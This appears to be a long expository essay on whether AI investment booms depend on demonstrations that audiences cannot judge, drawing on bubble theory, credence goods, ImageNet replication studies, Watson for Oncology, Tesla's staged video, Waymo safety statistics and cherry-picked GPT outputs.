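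Their full model is more realistic because competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits. It uses the ratio of a company's market value to its book value (the assets in its accounts minus its debts). At the NASDAQ's peak, this ratio was 8.55. They assume that NASDAQ companies would earn returns three percentage points a year higher than older companies for an expected twenty years, and that investors required three points a year more from shares in general than from safe assets. If the extra profitability were certain, the model would give a ratio of 4.87. Uncertainty of about 3.4 points either way raises it to 8.55.

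To check whether that much uncertainty was plausible, they calculated how volatile it should have made prices. The model gives an annual volatility of about 47%. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year.

The model can also explain the crash. NASDAQ companies' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. Investors who revised their expectations sensibly in response would have cut the ratio from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later, close to the actual figure of 3.5. Some companies' prices were harder to explain. Yahoo's required only a one in 152 chance of matching Microsoft's past profitability, but Amazon's and Priceline's required investors to expect them to beat older companies by about ten percentage points a year.

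Goldfarb and Kirsch object that a clever analyst can justify any price in this way, and that rational models do not explain why inexperienced investors make a bubble more likely. The volatility check is also less decisive than it looks, because speculation makes prices swing too. Pastor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally, and argue only that the prices of March 2000 can be explained without that irrationality. If they are right, prices that stay high for lack of measurement are not necessarily too high, and the last step of the claim fails.

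### Optimists and the chance to resell

In the fair-price calculation, all investors agree about the odds. Prices behave differently when investors disagree and those who expect a fall cannot easily act on their opinion.

The usual way to bet that a share price will fall is short selling. A trader borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor interviewed by Penn Today, gives the example of a share sold at $100 and bought back at $60, for a profit of $40. If the share rises to $150 instead, the trader loses $50. The trader often pays a fee to borrow the share as well. Because the price can keep rising, the possible loss has no limit, and a trader who is right that a share is overpriced can run out of money before the price falls.

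In one of the classic models that Wang and Chen review, Edward Miller showed in 1977 that optimists can set a share's price when short selling is limited. Suppose a third of investors think a share is worth $6, a third $10 and a third $14. The optimists have enough money to buy every share, so they bid against each other until the price reaches $14. The other investors own no shares and cannot sell short to push the price down. If opinions spread out to $2, $10 and $18, the price rises to $18, although the average opinion is still $10. A lack of trustworthy measurement can therefore raise a price by leaving people room to disagree.

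In Miller's account, nobody pays more than they think the share is worth. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that investors will pay more than that if they can resell. In their example, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period. Money received one period later is worth three-quarters as much. Two groups of investors see the same history but disagree about what it means:

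- After a period with no dividend, group A thinks there is a one in two chance of a dividend next time. Group B thinks it is one in three.
- After a period with a dividend, group A thinks the chance of another is one in three. Group B thinks it is three in four.

From these beliefs one can calculate what each group would pay if it had to keep the share forever.

| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
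|---|---|---|
| Value to group A if held forever | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to group B if held forever | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price with resale | $1.85 | $2.08 |

Suppose the share sold at group B's valuations, which are always higher than group A's. Group A could then buy for $1.45 after a period with no dividend, wait for the next dividend, collect the $1, and sell to group B for $1.91. Group A reckons this plan is worth $1.75 today, so it bids the price up. Group B can then plan to sell back to group A at the higher price when the dividends stop, which makes the share worth more to group B as well. The bidding stops at $1.85 after a period with no dividend and $2.08 after a period with one, both above what anybody would pay to hold the share forever.

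Resale does this only if the groups keep disagreeing, and in the example neither group ever learns from experience. Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, explain lasting disagreement by overconfidence. In their model, inspired by the internet share prices of 1998–2000, owning a share includes an option to sell it to someone who later becomes more optimistic. The next buyer gets the same option, which can add a lot to the price even when small differences of opinion are enough to make people trade.

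Inability to judge a technology could add to such disagreement, but a bubble doesn't require it. Goldfarb and Kirsch mention laboratory experiments in which traders produced bubbles in an asset whose fundamental value was certain. The traders were unsure only of what other people would pay.

### Why informed traders stay in

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) explain why professional investors might wait to sell a share they recognise as overpriced, even when together they have enough money to end the bubble.

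Suppose ten funds discover that a share is overpriced, one fund each month, and the price will collapse once six have sold. After six months enough funds know, but a fund that has just found out cannot tell whether it was the first or the last. The price is still rising, so each fund waits. If every fund waits eight months after its own discovery, the sixth one sells in month 14. The bubble lasts eight months longer than if the funds had sold as soon as enough of them knew.

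A fund decides how long to hold an overpriced share by comparing the gain from holding it with the risk of a collapse. Suppose the share earns 2% a month more than a safe investment, and a collapse would cut its price by 25%. Holding is worthwhile as long as the chance of a collapse in the next month is below 2 / 25, or 8%. At a 5% chance, the fund expects to gain roughly 2% and lose 1.25%, so it keeps the share even though it knows the price is too high.

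Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, did much the same. He knew that technology shares were too expensive but expected the boom to last a little longer. He resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Staying out was dangerous too. The Tiger Fund refused to buy technology shares and closed because it could not match the returns of funds that did.

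A surprising public event can end the wait, because every fund that sees it can expect the others to sell. Prices may then fall much further than the news itself justifies. A date that everybody knows in advance does not have this effect in the model. If too few funds sell after such an event, the bubble gets stronger for a while, because the sellers learn that fewer funds had noticed the overpricing than they thought, and they buy back in.

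A published test of a technology could be an event of this kind, so its absence could prolong a bubble, although the model itself contains no such tests. Publication matters because ten funds could each run the test privately, get the same bad result and stay invested, but might all sell if that result appeared on a front page. The ALPAC report had a similar effect on machine translation, though the agencies that withdrew funding were giving grants and had no resale profit to wait for.

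The professionals in this model know what the share is worth but not what the other professionals know. The model still requires someone else to hold mistaken beliefs, so Abreu and Brunnermeier assume a large group of overexcited investors who keep buying because they believe in a "new economy". They leave it to other research to explain where that belief comes from.

### When ignorance lowers the price

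In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof considered a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of the cars and buyers do not. His conclusion seems to contradict the idea of a bubble built on ignorance.

Suppose there are equal numbers of good, medium and bad cars, which their owners would sell for $10,000, $6,000 and $2,000 respectively. Buyers value each car at 20% more than its owner does, so both sides could gain from the sale of every car.

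1. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they offer the average of what the three kinds are worth to them: $12,000, $7,200 and $2,400. That is $7,200.
2. Owners of good cars refuse, since they want at least $10,000.
3. Buyers realise that only medium and bad cars are left, and lower their offer to the new average of $4,800.
4. Owners of medium cars refuse as well. Only bad cars sell, for at most $2,400.

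Buyers who cannot judge quality pay less here, and two-thirds of the market disappears. Investors should likewise ask why a founder who knows how well a system works is offering to sell the company. Levin (2006) recalls a related theorem in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of notes on informed traders who wait. If all traders are rational and start from the same beliefs, there can be no speculative bubble, even when some know more than others.

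Uncertainty raised the price in the dividend example because everyone was equally uncertain, but it lowers the price of used cars because the seller knows more than the buyer. An AI demonstration involves both kinds of uncertainty. The presenters know how many attempts failed before the one they showed, and the audience doesn't, but neither group knows what profits the technology will bring in ten years.

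An audience's ignorance does not inflate a price by itself. In another example, a start-up will be worth $100 million if its system proves reliable and $10 million if it does not, and only one in five such systems is reliable. Investors who know that rate, and who think the founder is as uncertain as they are, will value the company at $28 million. If they think the founder knows whether the system is reliable, they may offer only $10 million, because a founder who knew it was reliable would not sell for $28 million.

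Now the founder gives a demonstration. A careful investor learns little from it, because presenters can run even an unreliable system many times and show only the best result. A less careful investor assumes the result is typical, puts the chance that the system is reliable at 60%, and so values the company at $64 million. This more optimistic investor can set the price, because sceptics have no easy way to short a private company's shares. If the optimist also sees a 50% chance that an even more optimistic investor will value the company at $80 million next year, and a 50% chance that the value will stay at $64 million, the shares are worth $72 million to the optimist today, ignoring discounting.

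A warranty could stop investors' ignorance from raising the price. The founder of a reliable company could promise to refund investors if the system fails an agreed test, and the founder of an unreliable one could not afford to. Once some founders make the promise, investors will be suspicious of those who don't. So ignorance can raise the price only if warranties are missing and buyers don't treat their absence as a bad sign. Company shares rarely come with such a promise, but a business buying software can ask for a trial period or a refund.

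The four-link claim therefore requires more than an audience that cannot judge, because being unable to judge is by itself a reason to pay less. The demonstration must also make people too optimistic, and market conditions must allow their optimism to set the price.

### Credence goods

Used-car buyers eventually learn what they bought. Economists call such a product an experience good, because people can judge it by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced another category, the credence good, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Its quality is hard for buyers to judge even after use. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the owner still may not know whether the old part needed replacing. The owner would have to pay another expert to find out, perhaps as much as the repair cost.

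The difference between experience goods and credence goods affects how long a demonstration can support a price. Investors can rely on sales figures for an experience good, because disappointed customers stop buying. But customers may return for years to a seller of credence goods whose work is poor, so sales show that customers are satisfied, which is weaker evidence that the product is good.

A product can be an experience good for one customer and a credence good for another. Readers of the early machine translations could spot clumsy English themselves, but they needed someone who knew Russian to check whether a smooth sentence had the right meaning. Experts can often check a credence good if someone pays them to. As in the used-car market, customers who suspect they are being cheated may pay less or stay away, which gives honest sellers a reason to seek certificates and protect their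 reputations.

Toys are experience goods, and eToys' customers kept coming back. It still failed, because satisfied customers do not guarantee a profit.

### A comparison of 58 innovations

Most histories of bubbles describe only bubbles, which makes it hard to know what caused them. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying only winning racehorses, finding that they ate a lot of oats, and concluding that oats make horses fast. The losers may have eaten oats too. They therefore examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them. For each one they studied how businesses tried to make money from it, what newspapers wrote about it, and who was able to invest. They identified four factors that make a bubble more likely:

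- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, from selling sets or from making transmitters. By contrast, the US Supreme Court reduced the uncertainty about telephones when it upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents.
- **Companies that depend on the innovation.** Investors need shares whose value closely follows the technology's success. Many important technologies belonged to private companies or to large firms with many other products.
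- **A story that brings beliefs together.** After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation-related companies sold shares to the public. Polyester and the laser had no comparable event or story, and no boom and bust.
- **Inexperienced investors.** Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of all venture investments in the early 1990s. By 2000, recent entrants made 40%.

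Klishchuk's *Speculative Trade and Market Newcomers* connects newcomers to the resale models. Today's most optimistic investor pays extra because a less experienced one may be even more optimistic later.

The findings support part of the claim about demonstrations. Public events such as Lindbergh's flight seem to coordinate investors, and a boom and bust requires uncertainty. But inexperienced investors preferred technologies they could understand and see working. An 1885 scientific advance that was critical to the later development of television did little to excite the public, whereas anyone with a radio could enjoy a Metropolitan Opera broadcast in 1922. The people who bought eToys shares could buy toys from its website. On this evidence, a bubble is more likely when people can easily see that a technology is useful and wrongly think they know who will profit. A technology whose output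 nobody can judge may attract fewer amateur investors.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it came with many new investors and an identifiable story, but these are also two of their four causes. Their data are better evidence of what accompanies a boom and bust than of what makes prices exceed fundamental value. They also stress that the factors only change the odds, so a bubble can form with few of them or fail to form with all four. To test the framework beyond the original sample, they held it fixed and applied it to thirty more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays.

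Their comparison of electric lighting in two cities depends less on the definition. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. The lamps were visible for miles, so people could tell without an expert that they worked, but nobody knew how to make money from them because the electricity meter had not been invented. In Cleveland a small circle of wealthy businessmen financed Brush's company, mostly to hold the shares for the returns, and there was no bubble. In London a company formed to sell the same system became part of a wave of speculation in 1882. Electrical companies with £9 million of authorised capital registered there in five months, and in May shares in the London company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

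Equally impressive demonstrations of the same lamps preceded a bubble in London and patient investment in Cleveland. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and settled trades every two weeks, so people could buy shares they could not afford and sell them before payment was due. Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900. Easier trading may not explain the whole difference, because British law also differed, giving lighting companies local monopolies for a limited time.

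## Deep learning and the gap between a test score and a dependable product, 2012–2019

### The ImageNet result of 2012

The annual ImageNet competition tested whether a program could name the object in a photograph. Researchers trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every system on the same hidden set of photographs, much as DARPA had done for speech. A system had five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

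The best error rate in 2011 was 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that got 16.4% wrong, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers.

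The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired this part of the contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error rate on the same task at about 5%.

Almost anyone can check whether "goldfish" is the right label for a photograph, and the many people who can't tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer spaniel can look them up in a book of dog breeds. The demonstration and the measurement also came at the same time. When Google bought the three winners' new company in March 2013, their method had a public score, and Google employed specialists who could examine the work. The four-link claim does not describe that purchase. But nobody yet knew how often such a system would correctly label photographs from other sources.

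### The same test with new photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test as similar to the old one as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran dozens of published systems on 10,000 of the new photographs.

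Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. With one guess allowed, the best system fell from 83% correct to 72%. With five guesses, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their systems to the old test photographs. In that case the newest systems should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lay close to a straight line, with accuracy in percent:

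new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A system that scored 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, and one that scored 80% would get about 69%. The systems ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, so the progress was real.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to an accident in how Recht's team chose the new photographs. The team had tried to match the old ones for clarity, which it measured as the share of workers who agreed that a label fitted. With only about ten workers per photograph, some confusing pictures got full agreement by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to forty workers, average agreement was 85% for the old photographs and 81% for the new. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

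This clears the researchers of tuning their systems to the test, but it should worry customers. The systems scored about eight points lower because of a difference in clarity too small for a careful team to notice, and a customer's own photographs will usually differ from the test images by more than that.

Larger training sets did not solve this problem. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) examined 55 systems first trained on other data, in one case two billion images with text. None scored more than 1.8 points higher on the new photographs than its score on the old test predicted, although some did much better than predicted on sketches.

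According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking of systems carries over from one collection of images to another, but their accuracy figures do not. An investor choosing between two laboratories can therefore rely on a benchmark more safely than a hospital that needs to know how many scans in a thousand a system will misread.

### AlphaGo and move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in a Go match in Seoul. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Google DeepMind (2026) recounts that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

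AlphaGo's moves were hard to read partly because it was designed to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. That choice can look like a blunder to a commentator counting territory.

The audience could tell who had won without understanding AlphaGo's move 37, because the rules of Go decide the winner. The match was also a real test, since Lee chose his own moves and some specialists had expected him to win. But five games are a small sample, and AlphaGo's four wins are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true winning rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

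Google bought DeepMind two years before the match, so the match can't explain the price it paid. There was also little market for Go moves. In games and contests, somebody holds the right answers. The harder commercial question was what would happen when companies used these systems elsewhere.

### Watson, from a quiz show to cancer care

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The producers had the correct answer to every question, so viewers could follow the score. According to MIT Technology Review, that victory and IBM's zealous marketing afterwards won Watson far more attention than any of the 106 or more health AI start-ups founded since 2013.

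One of the resulting products, Watson for Oncology, suggested treatments for cancer patients. It showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, and hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news organisation STAT published in Scientific American, found that the recommendations came from doctors at a single New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system how they would treat each kind of patient. The system did not learn from whether patients lived or died. In a training session on bladder cancer, the doctors had to assign colours in cases for which they had little evidence. Yet a doctor at a Florida hospital was telling patients that using Watson was like getting "a worldwide consultation".

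Most studies of IBM's product measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. In a Danish study it agreed about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. These figures don't measure whether the advice helped patients. A system that always agrees with the doctors adds little to their decisions, and when it disagrees, only the patients' later health can show who was right. Three years after sales began, IBM had completed no study of the product's effect on patients, and no independent group had tested the product.

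Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, argued that such trials were unnecessary, since nobody runs a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because everyone can see when a parachute fails, while a cancer patient may die after the best treatment or recover after a mediocre one. Cancer advice is therefore close to a pure credence good.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a separate Watson project, almost $40 million of it on IBM, according to the trade magazine CIO. An audit quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* found that the hospital was not using the system on patients as of September 2016. IBM told Engadget (2017) that the audit had examined purchasing practices, not the system's value, and that Watson had been 90% accurate in supporting lung cancer decisions. Both accounts can be true. The project's leader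 told STAT that her team had spent countless hours getting the machine to cope with the abbreviations and errors in real medical records, and a score for good recommendations does not measure that difficulty.

Customers kept using IBM's products despite the bad publicity. In July 2018 the company told Fortune (2018) that its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017. The figure is IBM's own, but one would expect customers to keep using a credence good after criticism.

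Ridley reported in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* that IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell data and analytics assets from its health business to a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion for Truven alone, one of the companies it bought to build that business.

Watson supports the first three parts of the claim better than any other product of the decade. A spectacular demonstration helped sell something that customers could not judge, and years went by without a proper test. Watson is much weaker evidence for the last part, that the result is a bubble. IBM's total revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row by the time of STAT's investigation, and shareholders could see that in the accounts without knowing anything about oncology. The demonstration led IBM and some hospitals to spend money badly, but it did not produce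 a bubble in IBM's shares.

### The forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the 2012 ImageNet winners, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of image-reading products, yet the country's training programmes were offering a record number of places in radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

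A system that is accurate on a balanced test can still be awkward to use in practice. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show a cancer, and a system catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. It will find 9 of the 10 cancers but also raise 99 false alarms. Somebody has to check all 108 warnings, and only one in twelve will be right.

Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs and discuss the findings with other doctors. If software makes each reading cheaper, doctors may order more scans, so demand for radiologists could rise even as the software improves. An observer who could judge every label on every scan might still have got the job forecast wrong without knowing how hospitals work and what they would buy.

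### Tesla's 2016 video

In 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute video of a car driving through side streets, along a highway and into a car park. A caption said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the car drove itself with "no human input at all".

Testifying in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company had made the film. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. The system in the cars Tesla sold at the time could not do what the film showed. Carpenter's *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (2023)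 quotes Elluswamy as saying that the aim was to show "what was possible to build into the system".

Anyone who drives could judge the driving on screen, but viewers did not know how many attempts had failed or that Tesla had prepared the route. The New York Times reported some of this in 2021, citing anonymous sources, and the testimony became public only in January 2023, more than six years after the video.

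Tesla's shares rose over the rest of that month, which is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance about the video had been keeping the price high. The evidence is weak because owners had been using Autopilot for years by then, so investors may have learned little from the testimony.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Even an honest film of one perfect drive would be almost worthless as evidence of safety. If a system fails on a share *p* of its trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5%:

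n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works for small *p* because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 trials, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, one drive without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below 95%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied this reasoning to cars. Crashes in America kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of that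 size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same rule gives just under 4 million miles. But developers keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

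Passengers' own experience can't replace this kind of measurement. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which Waymo uses for comparison, someone who takes a thousand five-mile rides would expect about 0.02 injury crashes. In a car ten times as dangerous, the same passenger would expect about 0.2 and would still have an 83% chance of seeing none. Riders can judge a car's comfort and punctuality, but safety is a credence good for any individual rider, and assessing it requires pooled records.

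### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has published the most complete figures. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that drivers normally report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver. A million miles was too few to draw firm conclusions even about injuries.

By June 2026 the company had driven 271.3 million such miles. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

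| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck.

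Waymo's total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but the two figures are not directly comparable. RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies, and it is based on the national death rate on all roads. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its comparison leaves out freeways. The data therefore show convincingly that Waymo has fewer serious crashes in its cities, but they are less conclusive about deaths alone.

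The comparison has other limits, most of which Waymo lists itself. Its cities get little snow, the figures do not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any kind to allow for unreported crashes. It does not do this for serious injuries, so under-reporting there would make human drivers look safer than they are.

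An outside group, the American research body Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covered about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers also had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and other companies but could not calculate their crash rates, because only Waymo's mileage was available. Part of the evaluation lag therefore came from a lack of disclosure rather than from statistical difficulty.

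### What happened to the money

Carmakers and technology companies started spending heavily on driverless cars long before any of this evidence existed. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, and in 2017 Ford promised $1 billion to Argo AI, a company only a few months old. Uber gave up its driverless division in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen shut Argo down in 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

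Meanwhile, Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The company was seeking more than $15 billion at a valuation of nearly $100 billion, according to a picture caption in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026).

Slow measurement probably helped the early boom. A few million test miles were too few to refute a company's safety forecast, and a good video cost far less than a good safety record. The industry kept very few of its dated promises (6 out of 95 in the Chinese count), yet large companies kept funding it for years.

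But Uber and the owners of Argo pulled out before anyone had driven enough miles to compare death rates. Ford said it left because profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. A parent company that pays the bills can see the costs and missed deadlines without a safety study. Cruise fits the claim more closely because its decline followed a public failure, although that failure was a single accident, not a measured crash rate.

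Because of the lag, an outsider in 2020 had no statistical way to tell a company that would become safer than human drivers from one that would not. The missing data could have led investors to undervalue Waymo as easily as it led them to overvalue Argo. Later evidence favoured the technology, and investors put money back into the company that had published it. For driverless cars as a whole, slow measurement mostly delayed judgment of the technology, and investors paid for several failures while they waited. However, a valuation of $100 billion depends on Waymo's taxis earning a profit, and its crash record does not show that they can.

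## GPT models and the judging of fluent text, 2019–2024

Passengers cannot judge a driverless car's safety from a few rides, but anyone who can read can form an opinion of a page of text. Checking whether the page is true may take an afternoon in a library or years of training, and readers often don't bother when the writing sounds competent.

Readers could once take bad writing as a warning that a machine's output might be wrong, as with the clumsy machine translations of the 1960s. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in human writing, which teaches them what sentences usually look like. "She was born in 1867" and "She was born in 1876" look equally normal, so a model's false sentences tend to read as smoothly as its true ones. Readers could now judge an AI system's style and coherence for themselves, but they had lost the most obvious sign of factual errors.

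### The unicorn story

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model of this kind trained on 8 million web pages. The company's post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included several samples, and one about unicorns became famous. A person wrote the first two sentences, which reported that a scientist had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 added nine paragraphs in the style of a news report, in which the unicorns have four horns and an evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez finds the herd and comments on the animals' dialect.

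OpenAI labelled the GPT-2 story as the best of ten tries. It called its samples "hand-chosen", though it believed they were fairly typical. It reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical subjects.

Producing several outputs and showing only the best is called selection of outputs. If each output has a chance *p* of being good, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* outputs are bad is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of having at least one good output to show is therefore:

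1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one output in five is good, presenters who try ten times have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one good output, while a user who tries once has a 20% chance.

| Share of outputs that are good | Chance of a good output in one try | Chance of at least one in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

A good output picked from ten shows that the model can sometimes do the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would have only a 1% chance of producing a good output in ten. But the picked output does little to distinguish a mediocre model from a much better one. A model that succeeds 50% of the time is two and a half times as likely as one that succeeds 20% of the time to produce a good output on a single try, but only 12% more likely to produce at least one in ten tries.

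Selection is fairly harmless when users can do it too. Someone who wants a funny story about unicorns can keep asking until a good one appears, which takes five tries on average if one in five is good. Someone who wants to know whether a payment is taxable, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, gains nothing from extra tries. (Researchers who test coding systems use the same idea in a score called pass@k, with automatic tests to pick out the programs that work.)

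GPT-2's developers also reported that the model answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and they judged it far from usable in practice without further training. They printed pages of its unselected text as well. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. In May 2019, however, it released about 250,000 sample outputs from each version.

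Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. GPT-2's weaknesses were public by then, so the investment looks like a bet on later models. GPT-2's unicorn story may have made that bet more attractive, even if Microsoft knew that GPT-2 was not a finished product.

### The Guardian's essay by a robot

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion article headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. A note below the text explained that GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and that the editors had taken the best parts of each, cut lines and rearranged paragraphs. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the newspaper had disclosed this only in the note. Readers could not see the eight originals, so they could not tell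 how much the editors had improved them.

Combining the best paragraphs from several essays works much better than choosing the best whole essay. Suppose an essay has five paragraphs and each is good half the time.

- One essay has a 3% chance of being good throughout.
- Eight essays give a 22% chance that at least one is good throughout.
- If editors can take each paragraph from any of the eight essays, they have a 98% chance of finding five good ones.

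Editors still have to make the paragraphs fit together. The Guardian said editing the GPT-3 article took less time than editing many human opinion pieces. That is decent evidence that an editor could get something useful out of GPT-3, but the headline implied that GPT-3 didn't need an editor.

### ChatGPT as a public test

OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024. Users typed in their own homework, emails and recipes, and saw the first answer ChatGPT gave.

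ChatGPT is the strongest objection to the four-link claim in this period. Users chose the tasks themselves instead of watching a presenter's choices, repeated them as often as they liked, and compared the answers with what they already knew. Many returned, and some paid $20 a month for a better version. An investor could learn from this that people found the product useful, and did not have to understand the model or wait for a benchmark to do so. The public had been testing ChatGPT for almost two months when Microsoft announced a further investment, reportedly of $10 billion, in January 2023.

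In *(Un)stable diffusions*, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) see such launches as strategic spectacles that let people play with a technology but give them no say in how companies develop it. They suspect that AI companies could not have afforded to train these models without the "attention, hype, and hope" around them. This is close to the claim that AI bubbles can last on demonstrations people cannot judge. But products people like also attract attention, and the essay has no investment data to separate hype from satisfaction.

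McKelvey and colleagues also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called these systems "impressive but not robust". He said that people are impressed by a first demo but see the weaknesses after a hundred uses. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time will probably pass its first trial, but it has only a 0.6% chance of getting through a hundred without an error. Public access can therefore shorten the evaluation lag to weeks, if users notice the errors.

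People often don't check fluent text even when they can. In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received the answer that it was. He could have found the problem in minutes with a legal database, but he did not verify the citations. The opposing lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

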